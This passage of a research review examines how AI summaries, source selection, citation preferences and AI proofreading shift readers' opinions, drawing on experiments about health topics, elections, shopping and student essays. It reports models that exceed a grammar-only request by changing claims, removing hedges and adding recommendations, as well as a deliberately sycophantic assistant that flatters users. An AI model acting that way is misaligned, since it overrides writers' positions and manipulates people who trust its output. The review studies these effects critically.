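Participants in the shopping test saw either the review or the summary, but in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), the summary appeared on the same page as its sources. The researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. A control group saw only those results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page.

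Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write the summaries so that each emphasised only the benefits or only the harms. One summary, shown for the query "what should i know about raw milk?", listed help with digestion, protection against allergies, support for the immune system and better nutrition, but mentioned no danger. The summaries used only information from the search results below them, so they gave readers no extra facts.

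Attitudes still moved. The table gives the shift away from the control group, in the direction of the summary, on six-point scales.

| Outcome | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 points (d = 0.25) | 0.40 points (d = 0.27) |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 points (d = 0.09), not significant | 0.35 points (d = 0.21) |
| Views on regulating it | 0.06 points (d = 0.04), not significant | 0.34 points (d = 0.23) |

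People who saw the benefits summary and people who saw the harms summary had the same twelve results available, but their attitudes differed by almost 0.8 points on average, or about half a standard deviation. That difference is larger than either group's shift.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries shifted all three outcomes. That is true when they test both kinds of summary together, but the benefits summaries alone had no clear effect on intentions or policy. A direct comparison found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds on any outcome, so these results don't show that warnings persuade better than reassurance.

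Where the summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes (d = 0.17 for harms and a non-significant 0.10 for benefits) but made no detectable difference to intentions or policy views.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a summary containing nothing new can still change people's minds because they take its conclusion instead of working through twelve results. Repetition may also explain the effect, since a person who saw the benefits summary met the case for raw milk twice and the case against it once. The experiment had no group that read a summary by a human writer, which might have had the same effect, so the result may have little to do with AI. It also had no group that saw a balanced summary. The results don't show what GPT-4o would have written if someone had simply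 asked it to summarise the page, which is the case that matters most for mechanical use.

The setting was also artificial. Participants couldn't click on the results or open a source, and the median person finished the whole study in under five minutes. The analyst has a week and a reason to get the answer right. But she reads eight summaries rather than one, and if they are slanted the same way, the effect might build up.

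### Accurate but selective

The raw milk summary mostly selected and repeated claims rather than inventing them. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether invented claims influence readers more than selected facts do. The researchers used language models to write articles with a positive or negative slant. Some articles used only factual statements from mainstream media, selected to fit the slant. Others exaggerated, and others contained fabrications. Lies had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than the effect of selected facts.

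This fits other evidence that false claims aren't inherently more persuasive than true ones. In four experiments with a combined sample of 4,607, which included language models as well as people, *Truth Wins* found that messages written to be true persuaded more than messages written to be false. For someone relying on AI summaries, Allen and colleagues' result is more worrying, because a summary that selects facts may sway a reader as much as one that invents them, and a fact-check would catch only the invention. As with the health summaries, though, the researchers chose the slant, so the experiment can't show how selective an ordinary summary is.

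### Reading the source afterwards

One obvious remedy is to open the original. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether doing so after reading the summary is too late. The researchers took Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and edited them by hand to make a favourable and an unfavourable version of each. In the unfavourable camera summary, fast autofocus became slow and good battery life became poor.

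The 278 participants rated each product three times on a five-point scale: after the seller's description, after either the AI summary or four real customer reviews, and after the other of the two. The change in rating at each step measures the effect of what they had just read. On average, the AI summary moved ratings 0.64 points in the direction of its assessment.

That average hides large differences. The researchers' statistical model implies these shifts for someone with a typical earlier rating:

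| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Favourable | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

An unfavourable summary that came first moved people almost a point and a half, while a favourable summary that came last barely moved them. Some of the difference between favourable and unfavourable summaries probably arises because people had just read the seller's own description, so their opinions had more room to fall than to rise.

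Customer reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the AI summary. They influenced people more when they contradicted the summary than when they agreed with it, but contradiction barely increased the summary's own influence. So people who start with the summary can still reach a different conclusion if they go on to read the source. This is encouraging for the analyst, although a paper on school phone bans is much longer and less vivid than a customer's story about a shutter jamming during a photoshoot. She would also have to open the paper, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw AI summaries were less likely to follow the links beneath them.

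The shifts in the shopping experiment are much larger than the 0.10 points in the history experiment, which also used a five-point scale, but the two aren't comparable. Few people have firm prior views on a particular dog leash, and every summary in the shopping experiment was designed to be strongly positive or negative. Participants also answered the same question three times, each time after new information, which encourages people to change their answer.

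### Did the readers notice?

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing whether the influence was hidden. Participants ranked the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes had more influence on their ratings. The researchers conclude that people often underestimated how much the summaries affected them.

That is plausible, but a ranking of helpfulness is an indirect measure. A person might find a detailed review more helpful while knowing that they had already made up their mind from the summary. Across the whole experiment, the summaries were no more influential than the reviews, and they were less influential when the two disagreed. For many participants, preferring the reviews was therefore a reasonable account of what had influenced them, and it looks like a mistake mainly for those who read the AI summary first.

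Readers do seem to react to some kinds of slant. In an experiment with about 180 Americans and a further 45 in a control group, a model rewrote real news articles in a neutral or an extreme tone, with balanced or one-sided framing. The extreme tone made readers feel worse and trust the articles less, while the effects of framing were less clear. The experiment measured readers' impressions of the articles, not their conclusions about the subjects. Still, if an extreme tone puts readers on guard and a subtle omission doesn't, the omission is more likely to influence them without their noticing.

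AI summaries often sound surer than their sources, but that may not make them more persuasive. A preregistered online experiment with 304 participants varied how detailed and how confident an AI's answers were. Detailed answers with medium confidence were associated with the largest changes in belief. Very confident answers tended to change how strongly people held a view, but fewer people switched sides. So when a summary changes "may have contributed" to "raise", the analyst's view could harden without changing direction, or she might find the original hedge more convincing. The experiment can't settle which, because it tested answers to questions rather than summaries of documents.

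### What readers gain

A summary can shift a reader's opinion and still teach them something. Karell, Shu and colleagues, who also ran the history experiment, found in *Generating the past* (2025) that people who read AI summaries of historical events learned more facts than the comparison readers. Xu and colleagues cite older research in which summaries in general helped people remember and apply information better than full texts did.

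Part of the 0.10-point political shift may reflect learning rather than bias. Someone who learns more about why 65,000 people in Seattle stopped work might become more sympathetic to strikes because they understand the strike better. Shu and colleagues' results can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of framing, but GPT-4o's consistently liberal framing of other events is a reason to think that framing caused at least some of the shift.

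The benefit also depends on the summary being right. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had people make decisions using either a search tool based on a language model or a traditional search engine. The language model group finished faster, sent fewer queries and liked the experience more. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the model was correct, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. The speed helps an analyst with eight papers and a deadline, but it comes partly from skipping the reading that would have exposed the error.

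### Latent and prompted bias compared

Most of the larger effects above come from a slant that the researchers introduced. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o which side to take, Allen and colleagues varied the slant of their articles, and Wang and colleagues edited their summaries by hand. The shopping test by Alessa and colleagues is a mixed case. The models made a latent error by changing the sentiment without being told to, but the researchers then selected the examples in which the change was most likely to matter.

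The history experiment allows a direct comparison because Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write liberal and conservative versions of the same two summaries. To produce these, they gave the model a set of political opinions drawn from survey data.

| GPT-4o summary | Shift from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.10 points more liberal | 0.14 |
| Prompted to be liberal | 0.21 points more liberal | 0.28 |
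| Prompted to be conservative | 0.11 points more conservative | 0.13 |

The default summary had about half the effect of the liberal summary and about the same effect as the conservative one. Shu and colleagues describe the latent effect as comparable in size to the prompted effects, which is defensible on these numbers, if a little generous. The comparison mainly shows that the prompted effects were also small. A model instructed to take a side moved its readers by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, much as in the health experiment.

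The liberal prompt shifted liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative prompt had a clear effect only on people who were already conservative. One explanation Shu and colleagues offer is that the conservative prompt conflicted with the model's existing lean, so the text was less persuasive. If that is right, a latent lean matters even when someone prompts the model, because it makes some instructions more effective than others.

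The analyst gave no instruction to favour either side, so the default row is the closest match to her case, though it concerns an older model and a different subject. The prompted results are more relevant to what a company could do if it wanted its assistant to favour one view. But the two cases aren't sharply separated, because people's existing beliefs often shape what they type into a search box, as Xu and colleagues point out. If the analyst asks "how do phone bans help pupils?", she may well get something close to the benefits-only summary without having told the assistant to take a side, and she would have no reason to think that anyone had slanted it.

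## Can the choice and order of sources shift a view?

An assistant chose the analyst's eight studies on phone bans and left out others, and she read them in the order it listed them. Experiments with search engines show that order alone can change the opinions of people who have no firm view, at least when researchers make the order as lopsided as they can. AI tools also favour some papers, especially those that are already famous. No experiment has yet tested whether this selection changes what researchers conclude.

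### The same thirty pages in a different order

The best-known evidence is a 2015 paper by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson on what they call the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) attached the paper to testimony for the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Epstein and Robertson wanted voters without opinions, so they asked Americans about Australia's 2010 election, in which Julia Gillard ran against Tony Abbott.

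In the first experiment, 102 people in San Diego read short biographies of both candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine, where they could open any of 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages ranked from most favourable to Gillard to most favourable to Abbott. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Afterwards, everyone stated their choice again. As on real search engines, people mostly clicked on results near the top, so the groups read different samples of the same material.

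Epstein and Robertson measured the effect with a figure they call vote manipulation power (VMP). Let x be the number of people in the two biased groups who chose the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ the number who did so afterwards:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Before the search, 8 of the 34 people in the pro-Gillard group chose Gillard and 23 of the 34 in the pro-Abbott group chose Abbott, so 31 people in total chose the candidate their group's search results favored. After the search, the numbers were 22 and 24, for a total of 46. The VMP is the increase divided by the original total, which is 15/31, or 48%.

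VMP measures how much the favoured candidate's support grew, so the 48% isn't the share of people who changed their minds. The 15 extra votes came from 68 people. The table gives both figures for all five experiments. In some experiments, the researchers masked the bias by moving one result that favoured the other candidate close to the top.

| Experiment | VMP | Net gain as a share of people in the biased groups | Showed no awareness of the bias |
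|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 48% | 22% | 75% |
| San Diego, opposing result in fourth place | 63% | 28% | 85% |
| San Diego, opposing result in third place | 37% | 16% | 100% |
| 2,100 Americans online, opposing result in third place | 37% | 19% | 91% |
| 2,150 voters in India | 11% | 4% | 99.5% |

*The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a later paper on the order of YouTube videos, points out that VMP equals the winning margin if a group starts evenly split. For example, if 19 people in 100 switch sides, a 50–50 tie becomes 69–31, a margin of 38 points. So VMP is useful for forecasting elections, but Epstein and Robertson also describe it as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, which makes the effect sound about twice as large as it was.

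The effect was still substantial. After searching, 70% of the pro-Gillard group in the online experiment voted for Gillard, compared with 54% of the control group and 33% of the pro-Abbott group. All three groups had access to the same pages.

### Voters who knew the candidates

The Indian experiment took place during the 2014 general election, among people who had not yet voted and said they were undecided. They rated their familiarity with each of the three main candidates at about 8 out of 10, compared with 2 or less for the Americans and the Australians. The effect was much smaller. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig calculates that each favoured candidate gained 2% to 4% of the voters in their group.

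Zweig also objects to two larger numbers that often appear in the press. The first is the "20% or more" of undecided voters that biased rankings are said to shift. Epstein and Robertson got a VMP of 19.8% in India by removing the people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, on the grounds that a search company could learn not to show them the biased list. Removing those people is bound to make the effect look bigger. The other number, 80%, came from moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. They were one of many overlapping subgroups, and with enough subgroups one is likely to produce an extreme figure by chance.

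The analyst falls between the two populations. She has no firm view on phone bans, but she works in education and knows what a school is like, so a list of studies would probably move her less easily than the Australian election suggests.

### What participants noticed

The masking results are the most relevant to hidden influence. When an opposing result was in third place, nobody in the San Diego experiment showed awareness of the bias, though the list still favoured one candidate almost everywhere else. If seven of the analyst's eight studies favour a ban and the third on the list doesn't, she may well think the list is balanced.

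However, this measure probably undercounts the people who noticed the bias. To avoid suggesting bias to participants, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them, then checked their comments for signs that they had noticed it. So the researchers counted anyone who noticed the bias but didn't mind it as unaware.

Epstein and Robertson suggest that awareness even strengthened the effect, because the VMP in the online experiment was 45% among people who noticed the bias and 36% among those who did not. But only 120 people noticed, and the margin of error on their figure runs from 32% to 58%. The safer conclusion is that noticing didn't reliably protect them. (Explicit alerts about biased rankings are a different matter.)

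### A replication, and what it leaves open

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the experiment on questions closer to the analyst's. They recruited 1,137 Americans without strong views on whether artificial intelligence is dangerous, whether fracking is harmful, or whether people are born gay. Support for the favoured view grew by 25%, 31% and 18% respectively, a net shift of 10% to 15% of the people in the biased groups. This experiment did not use a mask, and between 29% and 50% noticed the bias.

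This is useful evidence that the effect extends beyond elections, but it isn't independent, because Epstein led both projects and used the same mock search engine. The data are also from 2016, and participants gave their opinions straight after a single search. Epstein and Li accept that the shift may have been short-lived, though they argue that repeated exposure to similar results could make it larger.

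A bigger difficulty is that real search results never run neatly from the best case for one side to the best case for the other. The experiments show how much order can matter, but provide little evidence of its usual effect. They also gave everyone the same search, whereas people ordinarily choose their own search terms.

### The user's own words

Search terms can narrow the results before any ranking takes effect. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with almost 10,000 participants. When people wrote their own search terms on six topics, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction, such as towards the risks of caffeine rather than its effects in general. The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was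 somewhat stronger (0.34) when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they were trying to confirm a belief, so most were presumably looking for information in good faith.

To find out whether search wording changed opinions, the researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Beliefs differed afterwards on all six topics, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. When another 251 people saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ, which suggests that the results caused the difference, not the search terms. ChatGPT's answers to opposing queries also moved beliefs apart by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though each answer acknowledged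 the other side. That test used GPT-3.5, a very old model.

Most people don't search in such stark terms, and the effect looks smaller when they choose their own. In a study of 751 people searching for information about caffeine, prior beliefs strongly predicted later ones, but the direction of the search term accounted for only about 7% of that link. Imposing a balanced search weakened the link slightly, from a coefficient of 0.64 to 0.55.

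Leung and Urminsky had more success when they broadened the tool's answers. They had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental ability. Half used a version told to be relevant and accurate, and half used one told to cover several perspectives in the same number of words. The second group was afterwards 0.58 points more positive about ageing on a seven-point scale, and found the answer just as useful. Asking people to run a second search themselves made no detectable difference, but that study had only 130 participants.

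None of this shows that the people with broader answers were closer to the truth. In Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, Leung said the team still needs to establish when broader results expose people to inaccurate material. If nine good studies of phone bans reach one conclusion and one bad study reaches the opposite, a summary split evenly between the two sides would also mislead the analyst.

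### Slanted sources and flattery

*AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an experiment from August 2026, tested attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of choosing one. It randomly assigned people to an AI assistant that presented information either for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. A Syracuse University page describes a chat tool with the same design, very likely the one used in the experiment. The tool draws on a separate collection of sources for each side, and its sycophantic version flatters the user over three to five exchanges.

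The slant of the information had a strong effect on attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by either, much as voters in India who knew their candidates changed their views less. People who tended to believe that machines are objective were more susceptible to the slant. People with more prior trust in AI were less susceptible, which seems to conflict with the idea that trusting users are most at risk.

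A request for sources doesn't involve flattery, so the finding about information matters more for mechanical use. But the bias was again prompted, because the researchers chose what the assistant could draw on. If the tool is the right one, they also gave it a stance, in which case the experiment can't separate the effect of the choice of sources from the effect of how the assistant presented them.

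Sources can also be lopsided without anyone intending it. In the last week of Japan's general election in February 2026, researchers asked five models from three companies which party made-up voters should support. Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, reports that the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions. The researchers attribute this mainly to which information the models could access. They did not test whether real voters would follow the advice.

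### Which papers models prefer

With scientific papers, the best-documented skew is towards work that is already well known. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references. Of the suggestions that existed, about 90% were in the top 10% of their field and year by citations. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references. The suggestions were about as relevant to each paper's topic as those references, and had the benefit of including fewer self-citations.

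Newer models do much the same. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten of them and found that the typical real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, in fields where the typical paper has 50 to 100. The skew toward highly cited papers was strongest in two GPT-5 models and weakest in the two models that invented the most references. Ten models are too few to prove a pattern, but making references more accurate may not remove the skew.

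Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, hid individual citations in 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to fill the gaps. The models chose more popular and older work than the human authors had. Some of the preference for older work was unavoidable because the papers came out after the models' training ended. The models also used fewer of their citations to criticise or contrast earlier work, 11% to 17% compared with 19% for the human authors. Where the human sentence was critical, the model's replacement endorsed the cited work in 13% to 31% of cases. Writing citation sentences goes beyond mechanical use, but these results suggest that a model's overview of a field could make the field look more united than it is.

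These models were working from memory, and an assistant that searches the web may choose differently. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested which papers models cite when they are given a set to choose from. They gave eleven models random sets of 30 real papers, drawn from a pool of 120, and let them cite at most ten. The papers had false author names, shuffled dates and no citation counts, so the models had no explicit sign of which were famous. The twelve most-cited papers still received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with the 16% expected if the models had chosen at random.

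Models from different companies largely preferred the same papers. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration, so asking a second assistant to choose from the same list would give the analyst a less independent opinion than she might expect. The models showed a detectable preference only when the number of papers they could cite was limited, as it is when someone asks for eight studies. Without a limit, they cited most of the papers.

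A shared preference could be good judgement. Eight experts did part of the same task and showed no common preference, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because one person did 41 of their 53 exercises. None of these tests measured whether the favoured papers supported a particular conclusion. The favoured papers might do so if, for example, an early study that found a large benefit from phone bans attracted attention and later studies that found no benefit did not.

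### When the assistant does the searching

"Deep research" tools run many searches, open documents and write a report with citations. They can find far more than a simple search. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a system of this kind that found about ten times as large a share of the relevant papers as a basic automated search. Human reading lists aren't a perfect standard for such tools, either. An LLM judge in the same work rated only 51% of the papers that human authors had cited as at least moderately relevant, against 86% to 88% for the best automated selections. (Authors also cite papers for reasons other than topic, such as a method they borrowed, so this is not simply a list of mistakes.)

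The papers that deep research tools find vary a great deal from run to run. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) ran one prompt three times on each of the tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The nine runs found 157 papers, of which only three appeared every time and 136 were found by only one company's tool. This is compatible with the finding that models tend to choose the same papers, because the two tests measured different steps. Models may agree about which of 30 papers to cite and still retrieve very different sets of 30.

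An assistant that searches also reads ranked results, and their order can influence it as it did the voters in San Diego. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two small open models research 200 questions from systematic reviews. Each available study had a score from −1 (against a claim) to +1 (for it), and either the supporting or the opposing studies were listed first. The average score of the studies the models opened differed by 0.24 between the two orders, though the available evidence was the same. Some of that gap is probably chance, because the measure ignores the direction of the difference and each search was short. The order was also deliberately extreme, as in the voting experiments. Still, an early finding can influence what an agent searches for next and when it stops, and the person who receives the report sees none of this.

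Conventional searching has gaps too. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) found that a carefully developed keyword search of two databases missed about one in seven papers already known to be relevant, mainly those that didn't use the field's usual terms. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* found that AI tools identified most, if not all, of the important articles on the weather pattern discussed earlier, but also labelled as important many that mentioned it only in passing. A list can therefore include nearly all the important articles and still give a poor idea of which ones deserve attention.

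### Invented references

How often a model invents references depends heavily on whether it has real papers to work from. When *HiSciBench* (2025) tested models on writing whole literature reviews, fewer than one in five of GPT-5's references could be verified.

| Task | References that matched a real record |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o suggests references from memory (Algaba and colleagues) | 43% |
| Six models fill in missing citations from memory (Liu and colleagues) | 40–82%, against 87% for the human originals |
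| GPT-5 writes a literature review (*HiSciBench*) | 19% |
| Eleven models choose from papers supplied to them (Alemohammad and colleagues) | 99% or more |

The methods differ, and the 87% for human references shows that some mismatches are matching errors rather than invented references. Still, the large contrast with the last row suggests that current assistants that search before answering should invent far fewer references than a model working from memory.

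A real reference can still be attached to the wrong claim. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) found that tools from Google and OpenAI had trouble identifying where information came from. The tools relied mostly on surveys and summaries of research instead of the original papers, and sometimes cited Facebook and Reddit. When a tool summarizes a survey, the analyst is reading a summary of a summary, and the extra step is another chance for a tentative finding to be restated as certain.

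### Why a missing source is hard to notice

The analyst can catch an invented study fairly easily, because she can look it up and find nothing. A misdescribed study takes longer to catch, but she can follow the reference and check the summary against the paper. If the assistant leaves a study out, she has nothing to look up. She could open all eight papers, confirm every sentence in every summary and still not learn that a ninth paper found no benefit.

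The quality of the writing won't alert the reader to a skewed choice of sources. In *HiSciBench*, GPT-5's reviews scored 4.99 out of 5 for content despite problems with their references. People also seem to make little allowance for what they haven't seen. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how people whose existing beliefs guide their search find confirming evidence, then take it as strong support because they don't account for the bias in their sample. Eight studies that agree therefore look like a consensus, even if the assistant selected them from forty.

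To find the gap, she needs a list compiled in a different way, such as from a librarian's search or her own database query. Comparing it with the assistant's list would show her what each one lacks, although the same paper could be missing from both.

### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment has yet linked AI literature search to the conclusions researchers reach. The search engine studies measured opinions, but the experimenters had arranged the rankings. In the citation studies, which measured the papers models tend to select, nobody then read those papers and formed a view. Research has barely explored how AI affects which papers reviewers prioritise or the quality of the finished review, according to *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026).

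The closest randomised evidence concerns the general public and is fairly reassuring. In trials with 2,858 people in total, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot taught people about as much as searching the web themselves. But two people can learn the same number of facts from different sources and end up favouring different policies.

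## Does proofreading leave the argument alone?

How much proofreading changes a text depends heavily on the wording of the request. When researchers told small models to fix errors and change nothing else, the models mostly complied. Edits made in response to looser requests, such as "revise for grammar" or "polish this", also changed how sure a sentence sounded, how much it covered and sometimes what it claimed. Nobody seems to have counted how often such an edit reverses a writer's position.

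The issue here is whether the analyst's corrected memo still expresses her view, which is separate from whether an edited draft then changes its author's mind.

### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

The most detailed test is the editing study by Abdulhai and colleagues. It used opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars, which 86 university students had each written in 2021. An expert commented on the wording and content of each draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked each model for five kinds of revision: a general improvement, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, a completion of the essay from its first paragraph, and an expansion. The students' own revisions show what they did with the same comments without AI.

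The researchers compared the revisions in three main ways. First, they used an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. They plotted these lists on a two-dimensional map and measured how far each essay moved when it was revised. The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions generally moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

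Second, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two versions of a text. A score of 0 means both versions use the same words at the same rates. The students' revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3, while the models' "minimal" edits averaged at least 0.57.

Third, they counted parts of speech. In the "minimal" edits, adjectives rose by 40% to 87% and pronouns fell by 31% to 56%, while the students typically changed these by less than 5%. Losing pronouns can affect the argument, because "I" often marks a claim as an opinion. One student, writing about making more places accessible to disabled people, wrote "I believe this would be an accommodation". The grammar edit by gpt-5-mini removed "I believe" and began the sentence with "This accommodation would make".

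### The "minimal" edits were rewrites

The figures for adjectives and pronouns did not come from requests for light corrections. The "minimal" prompt told the models to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the length but not the number of changes. Claude Haiku's general revisions scored 0.48 for word divergence, lower than any model's "minimal" edits. The label has already misled later work. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes these edits as the result of "minimal-change instructions".

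The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is closer to a proofread. But in the main analysis the models also received the expert's comments, some of which were about claims, evidence and reasoning. A model told both to fix the grammar and to improve the evidence has conflicting instructions, and it may follow both.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the grammar edits without the comments. With the comments, gpt-5-mini's edits moved the essays by 0.042 on the map and Gemini's by 0.033. Without them, all three models moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013. So about two-thirds of the movement disappeared when the models had only the draft and the request, which is how the analyst would use an assistant. On a map made with a different embedding model, grammar edits by gpt-5-mini and Gemini moved essays by 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the "minimal" rewrites.

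The students' revisions are also an odd standard for a proofread, because the students were improving their arguments and a faithful proofread should change less. One student's first draft was wary of self-driving cars and said the writer wouldn't buy one. The student's revision argued that society should not popularise them at all, partly because they would eliminate jobs. That revision changed the thesis more than gpt-5-mini did when it edited the same essay for grammar.

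Neither distance on a map nor word divergence measures whether the thesis has changed. Word divergence doesn't account for word order, so it would be 0 between "the benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks" and "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits." A large shift may reflect a more formal vocabulary with every claim intact.

### The sentence that lost its "perhaps"

The edit described earlier, which reversed a student's comparison of "perks" and "cons" and deleted "perhaps", was a grammar edit by Claude Haiku. The model also added the condition "until we can implement them efficiently" to the claim that America is not ready for self-driving cars.

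Both versions conclude that America is unready, but the edit reversed the student's reason. Drawbacks that don't outweigh the benefits are a reason to go ahead, so the edited sentence undermines its own conclusion. This looks more like a botched sentence than a skilful push for self-driving cars, although the added condition turns the student's doubt into a question of timing. In the previous sentence, the student had predicted "lingering tension" while the cars were introduced, but the model changed this to tension that would last until production costs fell.

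A writer who reread the paragraph would probably notice that it contradicted itself. The missing "perhaps" is easier to overlook because the sentence reads well without it.

### Three whole essays

Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models "frequently" changed the writer's conclusion, even when making grammar or "minimal" edits. They give examples but do not report how many of the 86 essays changed position. A count would have been feasible, since they used an LLM judge to label positions in a separate experiment.

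The paper prints in full three of gpt-5-mini's grammar edits, which were presumably made using the expert's comments. One student was wary of self-driving cars, one was hostile and one was enthusiastic, and all three essays kept their overall position after editing. The researchers chose these essays to show different styles of writing, and three are far too few to estimate how often grammar edits reverse a position.

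The model changed a good deal within those positions. The student hostile to the cars wrote that trials were "proving" that the cars created more danger than they were worth. The model weakened this, so that the trials only "suggest" that the cars "may" do so. The student ended by calling for better human-driven cars and driver education. The model kept that recommendation but added another, to continue "cautious, well-regulated testing" of the technology, although the student thought the existing trials had gone badly.

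The edits pushed the enthusiastic essay the other way, toward caution. The model changed the student's suggestion that traffic incidents "could eventually cease" to a claim that self-driving cars could "substantially reduce" crashes. It also added objections about hacking, legal liability and lost jobs, and called them "valid reasons for caution". The student's only reservations had been that the technology was unfinished, expensive and dependent on wide adoption.

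Both essays therefore moved towards the middle. AI summaries tend to do the opposite, making cautious findings sound firmer. This may be because students' opinion pieces start out bold and scientific abstracts start out hedged, which leaves more room to soften the first and strengthen the second. If so, an assistant might strengthen the analyst's "might help" and weaken a colleague's "will certainly fail".

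Some of these edits made the essays more accurate. Self-driving cars probably won't end all crashes, and a good human editor might have queried the claim that they will. A query would have left the decision to the writer, but the model changed the text in response to a request that mentioned only grammar.

### Stricter instructions

Chen and Chen tested a much stricter request, which told models to fix "only the grammar, spelling and punctuation" of a message and not to change anything else. They compared it with a request to polish the message while keeping its meaning, and with two other requests. The texts were mostly messages of 4 to 80 words, such as tweets and online comments, and the models were small ones that anyone can download.

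The researchers wanted to know whether a reader could still tell how hostile, polite or distressed the sender was. People had already rated the original messages. A separate program, trained on human-written text, then estimated each quality from the original and from the edited version. The share of the signal that survived was

retention = (correlation of estimates from edited texts with human ratings) / (correlation of estimates from original texts with human ratings)

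A retention of 100% means the program could rank the senders as well from the edited messages as from the originals. The table gives the results for hostility, the quality with the lowest retention. Tokens are the words and parts of words that models process.

| Request | Qwen3-14B: tokens changed | Qwen3-14B: hostility signal kept | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens changed | Llama 3.1 8B: hostility signal kept |
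|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only the grammar, spelling and punctuation | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| Polish, keeping the meaning | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% |
| Polish, keeping the exact tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| Make it more professional | 29% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

The strict request worked for both models, but the results of the polishing requests depended on the model. The instruction to keep the tone had little effect on Llama, which changed as much text as before. In one of its polished messages, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". This change removed both the insult and the claim that a drunk person would be responsible.

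This is the best evidence that a narrow request can produce a narrow edit, but it doesn't directly measure changes to arguments. A model could preserve a message's hostility and still change "might" to "will". If the same rates applied to a 1,000-word memo, a strict proofread would change roughly 30 to 60 words, and any of them could be a hedge. The analyst could check that many one by one, but at Llama's rate for polishing she would have about 360 to check and would probably start skimming.

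### Why models over-correct

Researchers who build grammar tools have studied this problem for years under the name over-correction. They distinguish minimal edits from fluency edits. *JFLEG* (2017), a collection of English learners' sentences with corrections, defines a minimal edit as a change of one or two words to fix an immediate error, such as a wrong tense. A fluency edit reorders or rewrites a clause so that it sounds natural. The human correctors for that collection were free to improve fluency, and a quarter of their corrections included a fluency edit.

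*Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction* (2024) explains that guidelines for correcting learners' writing favour minimal edits because the aim is to help learners express what they are trying to say, not to tell them how to express it differently. The same reason applies to proofreading an analyst's writing.

The standard score for minimal correction reflects this aim. Let P (precision) be the share of a system's edits that are right, and R (recall) the share of the errors that it fixes. The score is

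F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

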